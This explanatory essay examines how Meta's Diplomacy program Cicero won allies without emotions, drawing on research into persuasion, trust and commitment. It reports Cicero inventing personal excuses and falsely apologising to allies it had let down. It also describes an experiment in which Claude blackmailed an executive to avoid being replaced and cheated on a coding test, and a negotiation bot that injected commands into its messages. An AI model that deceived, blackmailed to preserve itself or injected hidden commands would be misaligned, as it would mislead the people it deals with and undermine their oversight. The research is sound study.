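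Cicero's input included the number of seconds since the last message, so it could probably learn to connect long gaps with apologies and excuses. If another player then asked where Cicero had been, a made-up story about being at dinner would be a likely reply, even though the program had really been slow or offline.

The researchers tried to stop Cicero from inventing details about a personal life by blocking a list of words and phrases. They compiled the list from games Cicero played against itself, in which people had marked messages that referred to things it could not know. The list caught ten of the 1,330 unfiltered messages in the sample. Such a list cannot cover every topic in a person's life, and some invented details still reached other players, including a claim to be on the phone with a girlfriend.

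### What Cicero's design left out

The phrase "without emotion" most clearly describes Cicero's design. Bakhtin and colleagues list all the neural networks they used and what each was for. During games, these networks wrote and filtered messages, decided whether to send one, predicted players' moves and the moves they would discuss, and estimated scores. None was designed to represent Cicero's mood, and no part of the program recorded how much Cicero liked or trusted each player.

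Cicero's information about another player came from the board, recent orders and the conversation. The dialogue model's input was limited to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), so older text dropped out. If England insulted Cicero in 1902, the insult would probably be gone from the input by 1905, and Cicero had nowhere else to store it. A human player could easily stay angry until the end of the game.

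Cicero could still behave as if it distrusted someone. In the truce example above, after England refused its offer, Cicero left its armies on the coast because it forecast an attack. England's next message could have changed that forecast. The planner's formula contained no separate reward for making England suffer, so Cicero had no reason to accept a worse result for the sake of revenge, as an angry person might.

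Human anger could still have slightly influenced Cicero's moves. Some people in the training games were no doubt angry when they retaliated. If people often retaliated in a given position, the planner's small bonus for human-like orders would favor retaliation there, and Cicero could then choose it over a plan with a nearly equal expected score.

Simulated games suggest that receiving more messages did little to make Cicero generous. When one copy of Cicero played against six programs that imitated people, setting it to send about four times as many messages raised its average score from 32.0% to 50.4%. The researchers attribute this to a pattern in the human games, where many friendly messages between two players tend to go with friendly moves. The imitation programs had learned this pattern and were easy to exploit. Against six ordinary copies of Cicero, a talkative copy averaged only 15.7%,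 and the difference from an even share of 14.3% could be due to chance. The experiment did not test the warmth of the messages separately from their number, but the results fit with a planner that checked friendly words against the other player's interests.

All this shows that the team did not build an emotional system into Cicero and that its strategy did not need one, but it does not show what the neural networks learned. Networks develop patterns during training that a list of components and their purposes does not describe. For example, Cicero learned to overuse masculine pronouns, though nobody designed a component for them.

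### Emotion concepts in later language models

Research on newer language models makes this gap somewhat important. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. They argue that a program trained to predict human writing will probably benefit from representing emotions, since a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. The argument applies at least as well to Diplomacy, where a betrayed player writes differently from a grateful ally.

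To look for such representations, the researchers had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, each about a character who felt that emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity, which is long lists of numbers, as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged the activity and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed some patterns that also appeared in neutral text. This gave them an "emotion vector" for each emotion, such as the pattern of activity typical of desperation.

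The researchers could then add a vector to the model's activity while it was writing, a technique known as steering, and see whether its behaviour changed. In one experiment, Claude played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector at a moderate strength raised the rate to 72%, and steering away from "calm" raised it to 66%. Adding the "calm" vector reduced it to zero.

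The experiment used an early version of the model because the final one recognised the scenario as a test too often. Even so, the large changes in both directions are strong evidence that these patterns affected what the model did and were not just a by-product of reading emotional words. In a programming test that the model could pass only by cheating, the "desperate" vector made cheating more common, often without any sign of desperation in the model's writing. Cicero's cheerful messages are therefore poor evidence about its internal activity.

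Claude is much more capable than Cicero's dialogue model, but the Cicero model's small size does not rule out something similar. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) steered nine models with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters, a range that includes Cicero's 2.7-billion-parameter dialogue model. A separate emotion classifier detected the expected change in 37 of 40 comparisons. In the smallest model, one doubling of the steering strength reduced the estimated probability of anger in the text from 94.5% to 4.1% and raised that of joy from 0.1% to 52.7%.

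Emotional patterns were less clearly organised in the small models than in Claude, where opposite emotions such as joy and sadness had vectors that pointed in roughly opposite directions. Jeong found no such opposition in any of the small models. Steering also made some of the small models produce repetitive or broken text. The results make it plausible that a model of Cicero's size could represent emotions, but they come from other models and mainly concern the tone of generated text.

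Researchers would have to examine Cicero's own networks to find out. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that simple classifiers can reliably use a model's internal activity to distinguish emotions. It treats whether the same patterns can change what the model writes as a further question. Cicero might contain patterns that make anger detectable but have little effect on its messages.

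The blackmail result is also hard to apply to Cicero because its dialogue model did not directly control its moves. In Claude, a single model both wrote the text and decided what to do, so steering could change the decision directly. If Cicero's dialogue model contained a pattern for desperation, the pattern might make a message to England sound more urgent, but it could affect Cicero's moves only through the conversation that followed.

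The network behind the anchor policy is a more interesting candidate, because it did influence the planner. It took the conversations as input and had started out as a dialogue model, so it might have learned to represent a German player's anger to predict a German attack. This would be a representation of someone else's emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate patterns in Claude for the emotions of the current speaker and of the other person in a conversation, and neither set was specific to one character.

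Even in Claude, the patterns mostly represented the emotion relevant to the words the model was processing or about to write. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state but found no convincing evidence of one, though the model could still draw on earlier parts of the conversation. They also stress that their results do not imply Claude feels anything. Finding similar patterns in Cicero would therefore not show that it had felt angry with Germany, let alone that it had stayed angry for three game years.

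Outside researchers have been able to run Cicero since its release, so a direct test may be possible. They could look for patterns in its dialogue model that distinguish gratitude from reproach, strengthen one, and check whether the messages change while the intent stays the same. A similar test on the anchor policy could show whether such patterns also affect the moves it predicts.

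## How well did Cicero win allies, and how much was due to its words?

There are three possible explanations for Cicero's success in the league. It may have chosen better moves than its opponents and gained ground even without much help. It may have coordinated better, using conversations to learn what others would do and fitting its orders to theirs. Or it may have been more persuasive, getting people to give orders they had not meant to give. In the Holland example, the two players are coordinating if England already intends to support the French attack and they only settle the details, but France has persuaded England if its message makes England drop a plan to keep its fleet out of the fight.

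The evidence suggests that Cicero's success was due more to better moves than to its words. Conversation helped Cicero coordinate with other players, but people coordinated with each other more. Independent researchers found that Cicero's attempts to change people's plans succeeded about half as often as human players' attempts did.

### Two conversations from test games

Bakhtin and colleagues published two conversations as examples of success. In one, Cicero plays Austria, and Italy asks whether to attack Turkey or head west. Cicero recommends a "lepanto", the players' name for an Italian attack on Turkey by sea, and argues that it is especially strong because Turkey has committed heavily against Russia. Italy agrees but expects to need help in 1902, which Cicero promises. The plan also suited Austria, which lies between the two countries and would otherwise have to worry about Italian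 armies.

The other conversation begins with the blunt exchange over Tunis quoted in the previous section. Cicero, as France, then tells Turkey that it can take Serbia and Rome instead. When Turkey calls these targets impossible, Cicero answers with two fleet moves, from Greece to the Ionian Sea and from the Ionian Sea to the Tyrrhenian Sea. It adds that Turkey can take Rome in the autumn, after which Austria will collapse. Turkey replies, "hm, you're right". Cicero persuades Turkey by showing it another way to gain centres, without flattery or appeals to friendship.

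In both test games, the human player was one of the paper's authors, and the team chose these conversations because they went well. The conversations show that Cicero could discuss a long-term plan and answer an objection, but not how often it did so with strangers. An author testing the program may also accept its suggestions more readily than a league player trying to win.

### Support orders in the league games

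The 40 league games provide better evidence about coordination. The researchers counted support orders between Cicero and other players, since these usually require some agreement. For the same positions, they then calculated the orders Cicero would have given before each turn's messages and the orders Diplodocus, the program that plays Diplomacy without talk, would have given.

| Average per game | Supports given to other players | Supported moves that the other player really made | Supports that changed the result |
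|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero's final orders | 6.88 | 2.60 | 1.48 |
| Cicero's orders before talking | 5.78 | 2.08 | 1.10 |
| Diplodocus | 7.38 | 1.58 | 0.98 |
| Human players in the same games | 6.92 | 3.51 | 1.72 |

The last two columns include supports in both directions. A support changed the result if the outcome would have been different had the supporting unit stayed put.

Talking during the turn raised the number of matched supports by about a quarter and the number of decisive ones by about a third. Diplodocus tried to support other players more often than Cicero did, but it had to guess their moves and was wrong more often. The gain is clear but modest in absolute terms, at about three extra decisive supports in every eight games, though a single one can be worth a supply centre.

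Cicero had 26% fewer matched supports than the human players, even though it probably had more units available to give and receive them, since it usually held more centres. Yet those players averaged less than half of Cicero's score, so better coordination can't explain why Cicero beat them.

However, the comparison mainly measures how well Cicero adjusted its own orders to other players' messages, so it could miss some of Cicero's influence on them. Nobody played the alternative orders, so the comparison used the moves that other players made after the real conversations. Suppose Cicero planned from the start to attack Holland and talked England into helping. England's support would match both Cicero's orders from before the conversation and its final ones, so the comparison would show no benefit from talking.

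### Games between programs

The researchers could test the value of talking more directly by running games without it, but only in simulation. They placed one program among six copies of another and ran 280 games for each pairing, with the single program playing each of the seven countries 40 times. An even share of the score is again 14.3%.

| Lone program | Against six imitation programs | Against six Ciceros |
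|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero without intents or message filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Cicero sending no messages | 13.7% | not tested |
| Cicero sending no messages and ignoring those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Cicero with a value function trained only on human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Imitation program | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Imitation program sending no messages | 1.1% | not tested |

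Against the imitation programs, Cicero scored far higher when it could send messages. A silent version with the same planner scored slightly less than an even share. The content of the messages hardly mattered, though. Without intents or filters, Cicero's messages were more often nonsensical or at odds with its plans, but it still did at least as well because it could send more of them. Across all the versions tested, the score rose almost perfectly in line with the number of messages.

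The imitation programs treated many friendly messages as a sign of friendly moves, because the two go together in human games. Allies have a lot to discuss, while a player planning an attack may have good reason to keep quiet. The programs could not check whether the messages reflected an actual alliance.

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, measured this association in human games from the site that supplied Cicero's training data. They used a language model to label eight negotiation tactics in the messages and compared players' use of each tactic with their yearly gains in supply centres. Greater use of each tactic correlated with larger gains. The correlation was 0.24 for discussing moves, 0.20 for building rapport and 0.15 for compliments, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Players who wrote more also used more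 of every tactic.

These correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.20 means that rapport accounts for about 4% of the variation in gains, and rapport may not cause even that. A player who is doing well may attract more friendly conversations, and allies who help each other have more to be friendly about, so sending more compliments might not help a player gain anything.

Cicero was much harder to win over. Against opponents like it, which checked friendly words against their own interests, good planning helped more than conversation. Extra messages barely changed a lone Cicero's score against six others, and removing the intents and filters made no difference. Removing conversation altogether lowered the score from 14.3% to 10.5%, but replacing the value function with one trained only on human games lowered it more. The imitation program, which could talk but had no planner, scored only 4.5%.

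Wongkamjan and colleagues found something similar in 180 games played entirely by copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and the other four were silent. The three sent ordinary messages in 60 games, only messages about moves in another 60, and random messages from old games in the rest. Neither ordinary messages nor messages about moves did clearly better than random ones. The best estimate was that messages about moves added 0.2 supply centres, whereas playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

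The true effect could be larger than this comparison suggests. The 95% confidence interval for messages about moves runs from a loss of 0.5 centres to a gain of 0.9, a wide range when an average player holds fewer than five. The experiment's main limitation here is that every message went to a copy of Cicero. Imitation programs overreact to talk and Cicero may underreact, so neither set of simulated games shows how people would respond.

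### Persuading people who expect a machine

Wongkamjan and colleagues organised 24 games between people and Cicero. Each game had two to four human players. Across all the games, people filled 69 places and copies of Cicero filled the other 99. Games lasted about three hours, with ten minutes for each turn. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 per game, and told them in advance that they would face a machine.

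Players entered their planned moves before each round of negotiation, so the researchers could see whether a conversation had changed those plans. Players also marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as truthful or a suspected lie.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, or 83%, counting a win by any of its copies. Those copies held 59% of the places, so Cicero would have won about 14 games even if every place had had the same chance. Twenty or more wins would then happen only about once in a hundred such series, so the advantage is very probably real. For each of the seven countries, Cicero also finished with more centres on average than people did. The difference was small for Italy, at 4.1 against 3.9, and large for Austria, at 7.9 against 1.0, though these averages come from small numbers of games, and people played England only five times.

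The researchers counted persuasion as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that had not been part of the original plan. They counted a commitment as broken if the sender did not make a promised move.

| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a detected broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
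| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People and Cicero both tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages. Given the message totals, that is roughly 180 attempts between people, of which nearly 40 succeeded, and 560 attempts by Cicero on people, of which about 60 succeeded. The difference in success rates is probably too large to be chance, but it depends on a few dozen conversations and on software that translated messages into moves. When the researchers checked the software's results, 81% of the cases of persuasion it reported were genuine, and it had found 72% of all genuine cases.

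Cicero's low rate is probably a poor estimate of how persuasive it was in the league. These players knew that a machine was present, and they suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of people's messages. Some may have preferred to work with other humans. The measure may also have understated Cicero's persuasiveness, because its planner was designed to ask for orders that the recipient was fairly likely to give anyway. If England had already planned to support the attack on Holland, asking for that support could help with coordination but could not count as successful persuasion.

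Cicero broke commitments less often than people did, which does not fit the players' suspicion, but this record is rough. When the researchers checked the broken commitments that the software reported, only 51% were real. Players can also break a commitment because they changed their minds, without having lied. The software also missed dishonest talk about alliances when it named no particular move.

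People admitted to 318 lies, 273 of them to Cicero and 45 to each other. The paper divides both figures by all the messages people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%. Dividing each figure by the messages sent to that kind of recipient gives about 5% for Cicero and 2% for other people, so people still lied to Cicero more often, but by a smaller factor. People recognised only five of the 45 lies that other people told them.

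*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), a later paper that tests general language models on the game, describes these findings as evidence that Cicero won mainly through strategy and suggests that special training in communication may matter less than people had thought. The 24 games support the claim about strategy, since Cicero usually won while persuading less. They provide little support for the claim about training, because Cicero could converse fully in all of them. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed a more direct test, in which people would play against a Cicero that could send only messages about moves.

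### Recognising Cicero

After each turn, the players in the 24 games also guessed which other players were machines. Wongkamjan and colleagues graded the guesses with an F-score, which combines the share of a player's accusations that were correct with the share of the machines that the player found, and has a maximum of 1. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end of the game, and reached 0.77 among people who had never played Cicero. The researchers conclude that people who know such programs exist can reliably identify Cicero.

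This conclusion seems too strong. About two thirds of the opponents each person faced were copies of Cicero. Someone who called every opponent a machine would have found every copy and been right about two thirds of the time, for an F-score of about 0.8. The final average was no better than that. Players clearly became more willing to call Cicero a machine as the game went on, but the score alone does not show that they could tell it from a person. In survey responses collected after the games, only 29% agreed that they could identify all the machines.

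The result does not contradict what happened in the league, where nobody challenged Cicero during a game. League players had no warning that a machine was playing and had half as much time per turn as players in the later study, who knew about the machine, had to make a guess every turn, and in some cases had played against Cicero before.

The survey also suggests that Cicero was not an especially good partner for people who expected a machine. In 52% of the 42 responses, players disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the machines, compared with 31% for plans with other players. Only 17% agreed that the machines communicated transparently, while 45% agreed that people did.

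### Borrowing Cicero's moves and messages

*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) separated Cicero's moves from its words in another way, by using Cicero to advise human players. The study ran twelve games with 41 people, some of whom had never played Diplomacy. Each turn, the program randomly assigned each player to receive suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither.

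Players gained the most supply centres when they received advice on both moves and messages, and advice on moves alone also helped slightly. Advice on messages alone was associated with worse results, plausibly because the suggested messages were based on the moves a player had already entered, so a beginner with a poor plan got help communicating it. The effects were small, but random assignment makes them more informative than an ordinary correlation.

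People also accepted suggested moves more often than suggested messages. Beginners accepted 32.6% of the moves but only 6.3% of the messages, and experienced players accepted 6.4% and 3.4%. These figures somewhat understate the messages' influence, because players often reworded a suggestion before sending it. Players said the messages were useful for quick, simple communication but inadequate for specific plans, especially when the messages did not fit their alliances.

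Copies of Cicero also played in these games and won eight of the twelve. They held about half the places, so this adds only a little to the evidence that Cicero played better than people.

### What "building trust" can mean

An alliance in Diplomacy often requires a player to give something up now for later cooperation. England might support a French attack on Holland, gaining nothing that turn, so that France will leave the Channel alone for several years. A human player can think about how a favour, an explanation or an apology will affect the other person's attitude over that time.

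Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model such effects on a relationship. Its intents contained only moves, so it also could not plan to keep an ally by sharing a secret, asking a question or explaining an attack.

Saying that Cicero "built trust" can mean that other players came to expect it to keep its agreements and acted accordingly, perhaps by leaving a border undefended. It can also mean that friendly messages and past cooperation could raise Cicero's estimate of the chance that a player would help. Cicero did not aim to be trusted in later years of the game, because its planner had no estimate of that trust to improve.

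Trust, in the sense of predicting whether another player will keep a promise, can be useful without knowing what that player feels. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used Cicero's value function to examine proposals between people. It estimated how much the recipient would gain if the proposer kept the promise and lose if the proposer broke it, and how much the proposer stood to gain by deception. A classifier that combined these estimates with the text of the messages was right about 95% of the time when it flagged a lie. This figure does not account for the lies it missed, but it suggests that payoffs help identify suspicious offers.

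Moves alone can win a player's trust. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, recalls playing Austria against Diplodocus in a game where neither side could send messages. Diplodocus, as Italy, moved into one of his home centres, which players would usually take as an act of war. It then repeatedly supported his units when they did not need it. He read this as an offer to cooperate and began to work with it. When he left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus attacked him immediately.

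Zijlstra also describes how Cicero handled allies it had let down. When it planned something a player would dislike, it often stopped writing to that player. On the next turn, it often apologised for not seeing the player's message in time and claimed it would otherwise have changed its orders. Players frequently accepted this as an understandable mistake and kept working with Cicero, which now had a better position.

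Zijlstra attributes the silence to the value filter, which he says rejected every candidate message because an honest one would have hurt Cicero. The published version of that filter dropped only the three worst of eight candidates, so other filters, or the model that decided when to write, may have contributed. Cicero probably learned the apology, like its other excuses, from the training games. Zijlstra gives no figures for how often it worked, and as a member of the team he may remember the striking cases best. But his account shows how a damaged alliance could survive without Cicero planning to repair it.

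The excuse worked less well when Cicero used it several times with the same player. A person who cared about the alliance might have realised that another late apology would sound false, but Cicero's planner did not account for how its excuses would affect its reputation. This mattered less in short, anonymous games than it would among regular opponents. Cicero also gave little weight to the past, and Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to it more often because they believed it would not hold a grudge.

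## What do emotions do for human negotiators, and what did Cicero use instead?

Wongkamjan and colleagues suspected that people lied to Cicero because they expected it to bear no grudge. If they were right, being ready to bear a grudge helps protect a player from lies. The economist Robert Frank argued similarly in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason* that anger and guilt make people's threats and promises believable. On this view, a negotiator without emotions should find it hard to keep an alliance together. Cicero had no known emotions and did well, so either alliances depend less on believable threats and promises than Frank thought, or something else in Cicero or its surroundings made its threats and promises believable.

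### Anger and guilt as commitments

Frank's argument starts from the problem that a player who calculates calmly has trouble making believable threats. Suppose, with invented figures, that a stab against England would raise France's expected share of the final score by 4 percentage points. If England retaliated, France would lose 6 points and England would lose another 2 from the fighting. England can threaten to retaliate, but once the attack has happened, carrying out the threat would only lose it more points. A player who cared only about the score would let the matter drop. France can foresee this, so the threat does not prevent the attack.

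An angry player retaliates anyway. If France expects that, the stab would leave it 2 points worse off, so it leaves England alone and England never has to fight. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, describes how guilt works similarly for promises, by holding people back from cheating even when they calculate that they would gain from it. Frank calls an emotion that works this way a commitment device. The game theorist Thomas Schelling had earlier described how people can strengthen their bargaining position by giving up some of their freedom to act.

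Anger can also ruin the person who has it, because it protects them only if other people notice it in time and back down. Frank's book opens with a massacre in the feud between two American families, the Hatfields and the McCoys. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* notes that the killing was unnecessary and led to revenge on the killers, and that a purely rational person would not have pursued the feud.

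Frank's argument therefore depends on emotions being visible and hard to fake. If anyone could fake rage convincingly, players who had no intention of retaliating would do it too, and France would have no reason to take England's anger seriously.

*Emotions as strategic signals* criticizes the game theory behind Frank's theory. It argues that Frank relies on "constrained maximization", an idea of the philosopher David Gauthier's, and that critics have demolished this idea. Gauthier held that a rational person can adopt a disposition to cooperate with others who share it, and keep to it even when cheating would pay. In the example, England will choose peace after the stab if it is free to choose. If its temper leaves it no choice, it is no longer deciding by the score alone, so it has not found a rational way to keep its threat. This is a serious problem for the claim that purely self-interested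 players can commit themselves, but it does much less damage to the plainer claim that people with tempers are dangerous to cross.

The plainer claim has some experimental support. In *Credible Threats*, a draft paper, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) describe a model in which people's anger depends on their beliefs. Messages can change those beliefs, so a threat can affect how angry its sender will be if the other person ignores it. To test the model, they let one side send messages in some groups, allowed no messages in others, and asked participants what they expected to happen. They report that the results support the model, including its implication that making a threat can commit a person to carrying it out.

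### How people respond to displays of anger

Other experiments have tested displays of emotion directly. *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Before deciding what to offer, proposers saw a film clip of an angry or a neutral face and a written threat demanding either half of the money or 70% of it.

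The demand for half was believable by itself, while the demand for 70% was less so. The angry face raised offers only when it came with the demand for 70%. Frank's theory predicts this, since a display of anger should help most when the words alone do not convince.

In *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations*, Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead (2004) had people negotiate by computer. Some participants were told that their opponent was angry, some that the opponent was happy, and some nothing about the opponent's emotions. Participants conceded more to an angry opponent than to a happy one.

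A second experiment found that this happened because participants used the emotion to estimate the worst deal the opponent would accept, and adjusted their demands to it. The effect disappeared when the opponent was already making large concessions. Participants seem to have treated anger as one piece of evidence, which they could set aside when the opponent's offers contradicted it.

Anger does not always help negotiators, however. Steinel, Van Kleef and Harinck (2008) note that some studies find more cooperation after anger and others after happiness. They argue that it matters whether the emotion is directed at an offer or at the person who made it. The other side can learn what to change from "that offer makes me angry", but will mostly take offence at "you make me angry". Many of the experiments also covered only a single encounter, whereas an alliance in Diplomacy can last for years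 of game time, long enough for resentment to do harm.

None of these people could check what their opponent felt. They responded to a face in a film or a report on a screen. This helps explain how Cicero's expressions of emotion could influence people even though it isn't known to have felt anything. It is also a problem for a theory that depends on emotions being hard to fake.

### Signalling goodwill

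Cicero signalled goodwill with a tone it had learned from human players. Results from a later competition suggest that such a tone can be useful even when neither side is human. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating programs that all ran on the same language model, GPT-4o-mini. Each program negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease or a job offer, about 120,000 times in total. A second language model scored the instructions for how much they emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs.

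Warmer programs reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading concessions, they also earned more points overall. When talks ended in a deal, though, they earned fewer points than colder programs, so warmth evidently helped by preventing talks from breaking down.

The program that claimed the most value did so by slipping commands into its messages that made its opponents reveal their bargaining positions. Those opponents' ratings of the negotiation put it in the bottom 4%, which kept it from winning the competition overall.

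The participants chose their own instructions, so people who wrote warm ones may also have written better ones in other ways. The programs had also learned from human text, in which thanks and agreement tend to go together. Their response to warmth may resemble that of the imitation programs that Cicero could exploit just by writing to them more often. In 1,550 further negotiations between the programs and 259 people, the people's ratings had a moderate correlation of 0.54 with the programs' ratings. This is some evidence that people responded similarly, but it leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained.

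In Diplomacy, warmth is a poor guarantee of good intentions. Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, studied 249 online games with 145,000 messages. They compared friendships that ended in an attack with similar ones that lasted, counting two players as friends if they had repeatedly supported each other over at least three seasons (turns). In one example, Austria answers Germany's plan with "Happy to follow through", thanks Germany warmly, and then invades. Cicero's "happy to do that" came from a model trained on messages much like this one.

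Players who later betrayed a friend wrote more positive sentences than players in lasting friendships, and they planned ahead less than their victims did. As the attack came closer, the betrayers became even more positive but less polite, while their victims became more polite and made more requests. The researchers suggest that the extra cheerfulness may be overcompensation. Another possible reading is that the betrayers became less polite because a stream of demands had made the alliance less attractive.

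These signs were faint. A program that used them told friendships that would end in betrayal from lasting ones 57% of the time, compared with 52% by chance. Niculae and colleagues also say the program outperformed the victims, who had not seen the attack coming, but this follows from how they chose the cases. A player who saw through the false warmth would have stopped helping, and the case would probably not have counted as a betrayal of an established friendship. The study therefore shows that false warmth often succeeds, but not how often people detect it.

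The human betrayers grew more cheerful before an attack, but Cicero seems to have often stopped writing to an ally it was about to disappoint, according to Markus Zijlstra's recollections in the previous section.

### Keeping promises

In Frank's account, guilt adds a cost to breaking a promise. Cicero's planner contained something with a slightly similar effect, the small bonus for orders that people would probably give after the same conversation. Suppose Cicero has promised to withdraw from a border, and the anchor policy gives an 80% probability to withdrawing and 20% to attacking. The difference in the bonus is

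0.003 × log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 0.004

Cicero would therefore attack if it expected to gain more than 0.4 percentage points of the final score. Even if people attacked just 1% of the time after such a promise, Cicero would need to expect a gain of only 1.4 points, which makes this a very weak substitute for a conscience.

The bonus also differs from guilt because it depends on how common a move is. If people in the training games usually attacked in some position despite their friendly messages, the bonus would favour attacking, whereas guilt would count against the attack however many other people had done the same.

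Yet in the 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues organised, Cicero broke its commitments slightly less often than people did. This probably had more to do with how Cicero wrote its messages than with the bonus. It wrote them to match orders it had already chosen, so it usually had little reason to go back on them a few minutes later. This made it fairly reliable for one turn at a time. A human ally who would feel guilty about a stab can make believable promises over a longer period, such as leaving the Channel alone until 1905. Cicero could make the same promise, but nothing in its planner would have made it keep that promise in 1904.

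### Punishing betrayal

Cicero had nothing to replace anger as a deterrent. It retaliated if doing so improved its expected score. In the example at the start of this section, Cicero playing England would lose 2 points by striking back at France, so it would probably not retaliate.

Deterrence does not require anger, though. Two weeks after Meta announced Cicero, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind published *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, which describes programs they built to punish broken agreements according to a formula. The programs agreed on formal contracts about the next turn rather than writing sentences. A contract could set a peace in which neither side would enter the other's territory, or list all of both sides' moves.

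When contracts were binding, programs that could make them won up to 2.5 times as often as programs that could not. The researchers then added "deviators", which signed contracts but could break them. The more sophisticated kind assumed its partner would keep the agreement and looked for the best way to exploit this. It won two to three times as often as programs that always kept their agreements.

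The defence was a change in what the honest programs tried to achieve. A program normally looks for moves that raise V<sub>i</sub>, its own estimated chance of winning. After another player broke a contract, a "sanctioning" program spent the rest of the game trying to maximize

V<sub>i</sub> − α · V<sub>j</sub>

Here V<sub>j</sub> is the offender's chance of winning, and α is the weight the program gives to harming the offender. The researchers set α to 1.

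The same formula applies to the example of France and England, with shares of the score in place of chances of winning. Retaliating lowers England's share by 2 points and France's by 6. If α is 0, the value of retaliating is −2, so England does nothing. If α is 1, the value is −2 + 6 = 4, so England retaliates, as it would for any α above one third. The α term has the effect that Frank attributed to anger, since it makes England willing to accept a loss in order to inflict one on France.

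When most players were sanctioning programs, deviators won less often than those programs did. A milder defence, in which programs stopped making agreements with an offender, also reduced the advantage of breaking contracts, but was less effective.

Kramár and colleagues next tuned a deviator to choose the best moment for its first breach. It kept its contracts until the immediate gain was large enough and the other players had become too weak to hit back. Against six sanctioning programs, the best version honoured 99.7% to 99.8% of its contracts, depending on the contract type. In the few games where it broke one, it waited until roughly four fifths of the way through. It won only 1% to 1.7% more often than the sanctioning programs. The researchers note that some human players also keep their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game.

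This is good evidence that a fixed disposition to punish can deter betrayal without any feeling behind it, but two conditions helped. First, the researchers had built the disposition in. Punishing hurt the punisher's own results, and when the team considered programs that could change their behaviour, it found some incentive to stop sanctioning. Critics of Frank's theory raise much the same difficulty. Second, the tuning covered tens of thousands of games, enough to reveal how the sanctioning programs would react. A person facing an anonymous opponent in an online league has to guess, so a visible temper would be useful there.

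### Playing without grudges

Andrew Goff, a champion Diplomacy player who helped develop Cicero and co-wrote the paper, saw Cicero's lack of anger as a strength. In a blog post quoted in Screenshot Media's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans*, he said that many human players soften their approach or "start getting motivated by revenge and CICERO never does that". He added that it carried out its strategy ruthlessly, but without annoying other players.

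Goff had worked on the project, and his claim about annoyance is an impression, since the published league results don't measure it. His claim about revenge fits the program's design, but "never" is slightly too strong, because the bonus for human-like moves could tip a close decision towards retaliation.

A player without grudges can make peace as soon as it is useful. In the truce between France and England described earlier, angry players might have kept fighting while Russia and Italy took their centres. Goff's remark about softening is also relevant, because sympathy for a weak ally can make a player miss an opportunity, just as anger can.

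The same readiness made Cicero exploitable. England could stab Cicero at a good moment, capture a centre and propose a truce on the next turn. If the truce was now Cicero's best option, Cicero would accept it, and England would keep the centre. An opponent who understood this could do it again. Cicero was less defenceless than the honest programs in DeepMind's first test, because it did not assume that people would keep their agreements and guarded against attacks that looked profitable. But once a stab had succeeded, Cicero had no way to make the attacker regret it.

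In the league, this weakness may have stayed hidden because Cicero's opponents believed they were playing against people. Someone who betrays a human player risks making them angry, and fear of that anger would have protected Cicero even though it had no emotions. In the 24 later games, players knew that machines were present and lied to Cicero more than to each other, which fits this explanation. They may have had other reasons, such as feeling less guilty about lying to a program. Bakhtin and colleagues had expected disclosure to change how people played. In their earlier experiments, in which players could not talk, several players said they had tried to identify the program so they could attack it.

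### Reading others and staying patient

Meta credits Cicero with "patience, focus and empathy" on its web page about the system. Cicero's predictions gave it some empathy in the sense of anticipating how people will react, but there is no evidence that it shared other players' feelings.

A few days after Meta announced Cicero, Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suggested in Communications of the ACM that a human player thinks about what others want and believe. For example, the player might think that a threat could either win Germany over or drive it into an alliance with Russia. Cicero managed without directly formulating such thoughts.

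An angry message could still make Cicero expect an attack, though its planner weighed that expectation against the sender's payoffs. This loosely resembles the anger experiments, in which negotiators treated an opponent's emotion as information but ignored it when large concessions contradicted it. In both cases, an opponent could gain by faking the emotion. *It Takes Two to Negotiate* (2023), a later study of Diplomacy conversations, finds that pronouns are among the best clues to whether a player is trustworthy, but warns that players can use such cues to deceive.

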